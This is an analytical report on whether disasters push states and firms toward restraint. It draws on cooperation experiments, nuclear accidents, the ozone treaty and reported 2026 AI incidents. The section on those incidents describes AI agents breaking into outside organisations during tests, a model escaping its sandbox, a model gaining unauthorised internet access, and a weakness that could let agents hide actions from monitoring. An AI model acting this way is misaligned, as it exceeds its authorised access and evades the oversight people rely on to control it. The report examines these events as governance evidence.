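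| Probability of loss after missing the target | Expected payoff from giving nothing in a group that fails | Payoff from a fair share in a group that succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None of 10 |

At 90%, everyone was clearly better off if the group succeeded, but nobody could reach €120 alone, so a player whose group gave nothing still did best by giving nothing. Half the groups failed in this version, most of them narrowly, as one would expect in a trust game.

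The loss came only at the end, so the experiment shows how people act before a disaster. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told the news agency IPS that groups that had failed might learn to do better if they played again.

Players also need to know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments in which a group suffered a catastrophe if it crossed a threshold. Players almost always cooperated to avoid the catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do, but almost always failed when they did not know where it was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

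A made-up example shows why. Ten players must together provide 150 units of restraint to avoid a disaster in which each would lose 20. A player gives up 1 for each unit provided. If the group has provided exactly 150, a player who withdraws one unit saves 1 but loses 20. If the threshold were instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, withdrawing a unit within that range would raise the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 0.2, so every player would gain by withdrawing. If the range were only ten units wide, the expected loss would be 2, and players who had reached the top of the range would stay there.

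In this example, cooperation breaks down when the range is more than 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg derive a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and behaviour in their experiments changed sharply around it.

Surviving an AI catastrophe might encourage restraint more by revealing where danger begins than by showing how severe the harm can be. If investigators traced the catastrophe to a specific capability, governments would have a definite limit to stay below. If they learned only that some advanced systems are dangerous, each government could still hope that one more advance would be harmless.

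### Playing on after a loss

Experiments in which the game continues after a disaster more closely resemble the aftermath of a catastrophe. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026) had 280 students in Hamburg play in groups of four. In each round, each student received 25 tokens and could spend 5 on protecting the group. If nobody did, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose 20 tokens. In one version, each contributor lowered that chance by 10 percentage points. In another, the chance stayed at 50%, but each contributor reduced the loss by 4 tokens.

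Players cooperated in 59% of choices when protection lowered the chance of damage, compared with 38% when it reduced the size of the damage, although protection was worth the same on average in both versions of the game. The first version matches AI better, since restraint is mainly a way to make a catastrophe less likely.

A disaster pushed players in both directions. These are the results from the version in which cooperation lowered the chance of damage.

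| | After damage | After no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had not cooperated and now did | 24% | 13% |
| Players who had cooperated and did so again | 80% | 89% |

With 59% of players cooperating, these figures imply that about 57% would cooperate in the next round after damage and about 58% after none, so the two changes almost cancel out. In the version where cooperation reduced the size of the damage, the same calculation gives 34% after damage and 40% after none. In that version, the simple averages show that people who had not cooperated were no more likely to start after damage than after no damage. Köke and colleagues find that damage made them more likely to start only in a statistical model that accounts for other influences, such as how many others had cooperated.

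The players knew the odds throughout, so they learned nothing new about the risk from a disaster, and a rational player would not have played differently because of it alone. Players who had cooperated may have felt their effort was wasted. A government that had regulated AI carefully before a catastrophe might likewise conclude that regulation doesn't work.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) reports an experiment with larger losses, involving 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units to keep or pay into a shared pot, which grew by 60%. In the main versions, each round had a 10% or 40% chance of a check. If the group had paid in less than 60 of its 80 units when a check came, its members lost everything they had accumulated and then kept playing.

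Contributions were 27% higher than in a version without disasters, and groups passed 58% of their checks. After failing a check, groups did not contribute significantly more in the next round, but they did in the second and third rounds after the loss. Their contributions then levelled off near the threshold. Groups that had failed by a small margin gave much less at first.

Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson suggest that players wrongly thought another check was unlikely so soon after the last. But players who had just lost everything also had less to protect. When the chance of a check was 10% and the other three players each paid 15 units, a player who had just lost everything could expect about 34 units from that round by paying nothing, compared with 29 by paying 15. The incentive to cooperate grew as savings recovered. Survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed much of what they valued might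 likewise take more risks until they had rebuilt.

The later rise in contributions is encouraging, but the disaster may not have caused all of it. These groups tended to contribute more over time anyway, and those that had failed had more room to improve.

Players in this experiment still cooperated when the threshold was uncertain. When it could be anywhere from 50 to 70 units, they contributed more than when they knew it was 60, and group contributions moved towards 70. The range was narrow and the potential loss was large. After ten good rounds, a player had about 300 units at stake. With a 40% chance of a check, contributing one unit less would save 0.6 units and add about a 2% chance of losing all 300.

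Covid allowed researchers to compare behaviour before and during a real disaster. In 2018, players in Spain took part in a game like that of Milinski and colleagues, and researchers repeated it in 2020. According to *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, groups of six played one round a day for 28 days and risked only that day's earnings. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reports no overall rise in cooperation during the pandemic, although the researchers had predicted one. Groups that began with a 60% risk of loss reached the target more often than similar groups had in 2018, and they kept this advantage when the risk rose to 90%. But the researchers found this only in exploratory analyses, and much else had changed between 2018 and 2020.

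The effect of a loss may also depend on its cause. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites several experiments on shocks from outside the group, and all but one found that the shocks reduced cooperation. In the Swedish and Philippine experiment, by contrast, groups lost their savings only if they had contributed too little. A catastrophe that people saw as bad luck might therefore encourage less restraint than one they saw as the result of racing.

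### How far student groups resemble states

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in the Hamburg experiment earned an average of €10.50 in the main game, and nobody could die or lose a war. The players usually knew the odds of a disaster and what would prevent it, and they never had to argue about who or what had caused one. In these respects, learning from a disaster was probably easier for the players than it would be for governments.

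Governments can also negotiate with, inspect and threaten each other, while most of these players could only choose how much to contribute. In their review of earlier experiments, Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson report that communication and intermediate targets make groups more successful, and that inequality makes them less so. Two great powers could communicate and set intermediate targets, but they would also face inequality if one were ahead in AI.

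Differences in results between versions of a game are better evidence of how states would behave than the success rates are. A known threshold might well help governments as it helped students, but a treaty doesn't have a 50% chance of success just because half the student groups reached their target.

Even the differences may not carry over when players act for others. Individuals from different countries already responded differently to the same threat. Before any check had happened, Swedish players contributed more than the group without disasters, but Filipino players did not contribute significantly more. Governments also answer to voters, who may punish a leader for conceding more than a rival did. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) tried to approximate this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played three games in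 a row. As the title indicates, the most successful strategies were extortionate, meaning they pushed others into contributing more than their share. After a catastrophe, a government that behaved this way might sincerely want a moratorium and still try to make its rival bear most of the burden.

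## What states and firms did after real accidents

Governments and companies responding to real accidents had far more at stake than the students in these experiments. None of the accidents described here led to a worldwide ban on a technology. One led to bans in individual countries, several led to new rules or treaties, and some changed very little.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to hide the accident. Two days later, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden measured unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure.

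By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident's time, place and nature if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger another country. It took effect a month later. The other convention covers help for countries that have had an accident. The duty to notify is still in force, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties.

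Governments agreed to warn each other about accidents and went on using nuclear power. Neither convention limits how many reactors a state may build or run.

A duty to warn is easier to keep than a ban because a state gains little by breaking it. Suppose a prompt warning from a neighbour adds 5 to a state's payoff, and the embarrassment of reporting its own accident subtracts 1. Two states that both report get 4 each, two silent states get 0, and a silent state with a reporting neighbour gets 5. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but if the states threaten to stop reporting after a breach, the duty holds when the discount factor is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2, compared with 0.29 for the ban in the first example.

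The Swedish measurements made silence even less attractive. If neighbours will discover an accident anyway, a state that hides it is embarrassed by both the accident and the lie. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 2. Staying silent while its neighbour reports now yields 3 instead of 5, so the state does better by reporting, even without the threat of punishment. Neighbours couldn't detect an accident inside an AI company this way, because it releases no radiation.

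Governments could also move quickly because the IAEA already existed. It had nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, both sides in the Cold War accepted it, and the Soviet Union was a member. A new organisation would probably have taken years to set up.

After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear plant operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their performance. Operators around the world set up a similar association after Chernobyl. They had good reason to police each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The two AI firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also share the damage from a disaster, but unlike the nuclear operators, they are competing for an advantage that grows with speed.

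Three Mile Island led to no treaty. It released very little radiation and did no harm abroad, so the United States could respond with its own rules. Those rules were strict enough that regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. One accident can therefore stop most new construction in one country and have almost no effect on agreements between countries.

### Fukushima and two opposite decisions

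The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant led Germany to give up nuclear power, while Japan eventually went back to it.

A 2002 law set out Germany's gradual exit from nuclear power, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government postponed the exit in 2010. According to Clean Energy Wire (2021), seven plants received eight more years and the other ten 14, and some 40,000 people protested in Berlin. Within days of the Fukushima accident, the same government suspended the extension and shut the seven oldest reactors, both for three months.

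This moratorium became a ban. According to BASE, the federal office responsible for nuclear waste, an ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament voted for the exit by a large majority in June 2011. When the law took effect that August, eight reactors lost their permission to operate, and the law set closing dates for the others. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late, because parliament had extended their operation in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

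The Fukushima accident had not made German reactors more dangerous. It may have changed the government's view of the risk, or only what voters would tolerate, and we can't tell which from the decision to close the reactors alone. But Germany already had a large protest movement and a nuclear exit plan that had once been law. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a disaster mainly helps people who have prepared for it.

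Germany could also stop without waiting for its neighbours, because giving up nuclear power doesn't make a country lose a race. It did have to replace the electricity, which had been about a quarter of its total. Germany's position roughly matches the case in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model where the winner's advantage, W, is zero. Both thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe then fall to −1, so a state pauses whatever its rival does. Germany's exit therefore counts against the claim that no state will give up a valuable technology alone, but a government that thinks coming second in AI would be ruinous faces a different decision.

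Switzerland also decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, and Italian voters rejected a return to it, but many other countries kept using it. DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations* reported that 13 of the 27 EU countries intended to use nuclear power in the coming years. France, with 57 reactors, planned to remain Europe's leading nuclear country, and the Netherlands and Poland planned to expand. Germans therefore still face much of the risk of an accident across the border.

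Germany's ban is still in force, although the current chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. In June 2026, former managers of German nuclear plants asked him to restart the reactors. They cited a report by the Radiant Energy Group and a pro-nuclear association, which claims that up to 14 could run again. These are advocates of nuclear power, whereas Digi24 describes reopening the closed plants as unfeasible in the short term. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), even the managers accept that the plants' owners have no interest in running them under current rules.

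A government that wanted to restart the reactors would need to change the law, find investors and stop the dismantling. Each year of dismantling makes a restart more expensive, so the ban becomes harder to reverse. The pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, becomes more tempting to break over time.

All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, for the first time in 42 years. The government created a new regulator that September and introduced stricter standards in July 2013. One plant restarted in 2012, but Japan otherwise went without nuclear power until August 2015, when the first reactor restarted under the new standards. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) lists nine restarted reactors by mid-2018 and 15 by January 2026.

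Japan in effect had a moratorium that ended for each reactor when it met the new standards and secured local approval. The stricter regulation that replaced the moratorium has partly survived. In 2012, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation in principle, but a 2023 law lets some run for more than 60.

The benefits of nuclear power also grew. In February 2025, the Japanese government dropped its promise to rely on it as little as possible, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In January 2026, the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) links that plant's operation to high demand for electricity during a global oil crisis. Perhaps people thought nuclear power was as dangerous as before, but the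 electricity had become more valuable, and that can end a moratorium just as a fall in fear can.

Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, but Japan, where the accident happened, did not. The worst-hit country did not show the most restraint, which fits the earlier result that past losses cancel out when a country compares its remaining options. Each country's decision depended on how it judged those options.

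Regulation after a disaster also depends on catching companies that break the rules. In January 2026, it emerged that Chūbu Electric Power had misled the regulator even after Fukushima, by falsifying data on earthquake resistance at its Hamaoka plant. The regulator later said the company had tried to hide evidence after the investigation began. In September, the company's president and chairman resigned, and it withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

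Fukushima led to less international change than Chernobyl, although both received the highest rating on the scale for nuclear accidents. After Fukushima, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. They already had the two conventions adopted after Chernobyl in 1986, and most of the harm from Fukushima had fallen on Japan.

### What helps a crisis to produce an agreement

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, studied what would let governments turn an AI crisis into lasting rules. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, compares three crises outside AI.

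| Crisis | Scale | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Over $2 trillion in asset value lost | Stricter rules on banks' capital and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry, 2017, an attack that locked computers and demanded ransoms | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Stronger crisis management in Britain, but little new international governance |
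| Covid, from 2019 | Over 7 million recorded deaths | A pandemic agreement with important parts missing or non-binding |

Covid was the deadliest of these crises, but it did not produce the strongest rules. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to four conditions: people agree on what went wrong, the harm hits all major powers about equally, the affected field has experts whom others trust, and governments can act through existing institutions. They think the financial crisis met these conditions. During Covid, governments argued about where the virus had come from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another.

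In a trust game, three conditions can help governments move from joint racing to joint restraint after an accident. If both governments accept the same explanation of the accident, they are more likely to revise their estimates of the risk in the same direction. An existing institution lets each see what the other is doing, and a treaty drafted in advance specifies what restraint would require.

In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, a disaster that hurts leader and follower equally has no effect on the race, because the harm cancels out. Wilkinson and colleagues, however, consider equal harm helpful to restraint. Both can be right, because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy regardless, while equal harm gives every government a reason to want joint restraint when it is possible. After the financial crisis, governments could expect others to tighten their rules too, and none stood to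 win a final victory by leaving its banks unregulated.

Preparation can shorten the negotiations. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in cooling. An American-led draft was ready years before governments had the political will to adopt it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in sections, so that governments can choose the parts that suit a particular crisis. They also want national AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, and governments to have direct lines of communication like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

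Such preparation would help most if each side already wanted to stop and doubted only the other. It would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state wants to race even if it is sure that its rival has stopped. The present situation, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, is close to this. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential models. They expect a crisis to weaken this resistance until attention moves on and old interests regain their influence.

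Wilkinson and colleagues have limited evidence for that expectation. They chose the three crises partly because the responses differed, then explained the differences using conditions drawn from the same crises. Someone would have to test those conditions on other crises before treating them as a forecast. None of the three crises interrupted a contest between great powers for a decisive advantage, and none led to a ban (banks, for example, still lend money, under tighter limits).

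### Restraint before a disaster

Governments have also phased out a technology before it caused a recognisable disaster. In 1974, the scientists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for about a decade. In 1985, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Every country has since ratified it, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

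The ozone hole was a warning shot because it changed how people judged a danger before most of the harm arrived. But the payoffs had changed too. The American company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, so it stood to gain from regulation it had once opposed. Countries also faced the threat of trade sanctions under the Montreal Protocol, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

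Trade sanctions and substitutes can turn the prisoner's dilemma in this report's first example into a trust game, even if nobody fears a disaster more than before. In that example, a state gets 8 if it races while its rival stops, and 6 if both stop. A trade sanction of 3 would lower the 8 to 5, so a state would do better to stop if its rival stopped. A substitute that made the forbidden technology worth 3 less to a lone user would have the same effect.

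The protocol also started with modest limits, which governments later tightened. The low starting point made it cheaper to join and gave companies time to switch. Among these cases, the protocol is the best evidence that states can almost eliminate a profitable technology by agreement. But AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A safer kind of AI that was nearly as useful might fill that role, although governments that want AI for military power may not accept anything weaker.

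States have dropped weapons without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which were meant to spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments have also abandoned most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. Competition between states therefore doesn't guarantee that every dangerous technology gets built.

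It is harder to know why they stopped. Dropping a weapon counts as restraint if the government thought it too dangerous, but not if it found the weapon useless or too expensive. In the models, a government in the second case has a small winner's advantage. Past restraint also tended to be easier when a technology promised no profit until it was finished, or when one institution controlled it. AI companies earn money before the technology is finished, and several of them compete.

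### The missing cases

Historians and campaigners are more likely to remember a disaster that led to a treaty than one that led only to an official report. Suppose that ten out of 100 disasters led to international agreements. If researchers write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the 18 disasters in their collection will have led to agreements, compared with 10% of all 100.

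Some responses were weaker. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to revise existing health rules, and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to many calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. Governments had therefore been warned about pandemics more than once before Covid.

A collection of cases that leaves out failures can also mislead people about what causes success. The IAEA's existence almost certainly helped after Chernobyl, but the World Health Organization existed before Covid and governments still failed to coordinate. If researchers looked only at successes, having an institution already in place would seem to be enough for governments to coordinate.

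Governments may have turned down dangerous technologies far more often than people realise, because a weapon that nobody built may survive only as a proposal in an archive. General histories of technology therefore probably make restraint look too rare, while collections of disasters probably make treaties look too common. Researchers can't combine these two errors to estimate how likely a ban on AI would be.

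These collections also have a gap that better research can't fill, because they can only include disasters that left someone alive to study the response.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

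On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Both companies' incidents were at most warning shots, far smaller in scale than a war or a pandemic. They show how firms and governments react to a small loss of control, which may differ from how they would react to a catastrophe.

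OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where a company tests a system. OpenAI said in September that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

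Another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet in September through a configuration error, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments and fixed the flaws they found.

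Outsiders could confirm only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

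OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that internal tests had found that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic's pause was narrower. In August, the company said that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies later resumed the work they had paused.

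### Which models the companies' responses fit

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, a company races no matter what its rivals do, so these pauses are evidence against that model. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months, apparently without a promise that anyone else would stop. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy fits better, because a firm slightly above the safety threshold may stop until safety catches up. OpenAI restarted once it had repaired its defences, roughly as that strategy prescribes.

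Tan's model is also consistent with the pauses, because it gives a developer more reason to hold back if it bears more of the damage than its rivals. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which presumably damages its reputation far more than Anthropic's or Google's. A catastrophe that harmed everyone equally might therefore give one company less reason to hold back, relative to its rivals, than these smaller incidents did.

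The shelved release is more ambiguous. OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned by selling the model in October, and a company that feared losing customers above everything else would have released it. But cancelling a release doesn't stop development. A company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and in Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress, rivals can't see unreleased capabilities.

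In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei tried to extend restraint to the whole industry with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that Amodei was right.

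Altman's promise to match Anthropic looks like a move in a trust game, and the evaluators could make cooperation easier in such a game by shortening the time that a company can race unnoticed. But a company gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by slowing down, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also accept them, to reassure the public or to learn what its rivals would agree to, and then continue at full speed. Agreeing on a pace, as Amodei's second proposal suggests, would reveal more about which game the companies are in.

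ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. In Polborn's model, the least restricted developer sets the risk for everyone, so his position would matter a great deal.

### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board, but Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's report that month.

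The accord fits models in which development continues because nobody changes the companies' payoffs. As in the earlier example with fines, audits alone leave both companies racing. The accord could still help a government that wanted to impose penalties after a catastrophe, because auditors would already be in place, much as the IAEA was in 1986.

Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in September. A government would say this if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, if it considered the danger small, or if it were in a trust game and expected China to race. The refusal to slow down therefore can't show which model is correct, but it is evidence that a few alarming incidents would not be enough to make this government favour a halt.

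The United States and China did agree to talk. Axios and Reuters reported in September that, after Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November. The channel resembles the convention on nuclear accidents more than a treaty limiting AI, because each side may learn sooner about a danger that could spread to it and neither has to give up any capability. The small example about warnings suggests why two rivals might agree to this while still racing.

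The two countries set up the channel before a catastrophe, which is mildly encouraging because governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl. But a government can hide an AI incident more easily than a cloud of radiation, so the channel will depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear agreement does.

In 2026, the companies paused and the American government refused to. This went against the earlier argument that states have more reason for restraint than companies because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The incidents may have been too small for that difference to matter. They embarrassed particular companies but did little damage to the country, and the government still worried about falling behind China. A real catastrophe could reverse this pattern, because a state would have to weigh losses that its companies could escape through bankruptcy.

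### Why short pauses are weak evidence about a ban

An 11-day pause sets a developer back very little compared with a ban. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, and 11 days is 3% of that time. OpenAI could therefore pause without risking much of whatever lead it had, and it expected to restart with better security.

In the first payoff table, a player whose rival races gets 1 by racing and −2 by stopping, so stopping lowers its payoff by 3. Suppose this is the loss from stopping for a year, and that the loss is proportional to time. An 11-day pause then lowers the payoff by 0.09. If another disaster would mean a loss of 10, the pause is worthwhile as long as the repairs made during it lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.9 percentage points. A year-long stop would have to lower it by 30 points. A company could sensibly accept the pause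 and refuse the year-long stop without changing its mind about the risk.

This is why a short pause reveals little about whether a company would join a ban. Suppose an observer gives a company a 20% chance of being willing to join. If 90% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones would pause briefly to repair a security flaw, seeing such a pause raises the observer's estimate only to 22%. Stopping for a year while rivals continued would be much more informative. If 50% of willing companies but only 5% of unwilling ones would do that, the estimate would rise from 20% to 71%.

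The pauses also didn't test the hardest parts of a ban. OpenAI didn't have to prove to a foreign government that its computers were idle, and nobody had to decide how to punish a breach. The company chose when to start, which work to stop and when the repairs were good enough. Germany's nuclear exit also began as a short pause, a three-month suspension. It became permanent because parliament passed a law that took the decision away from the companies running the plants.
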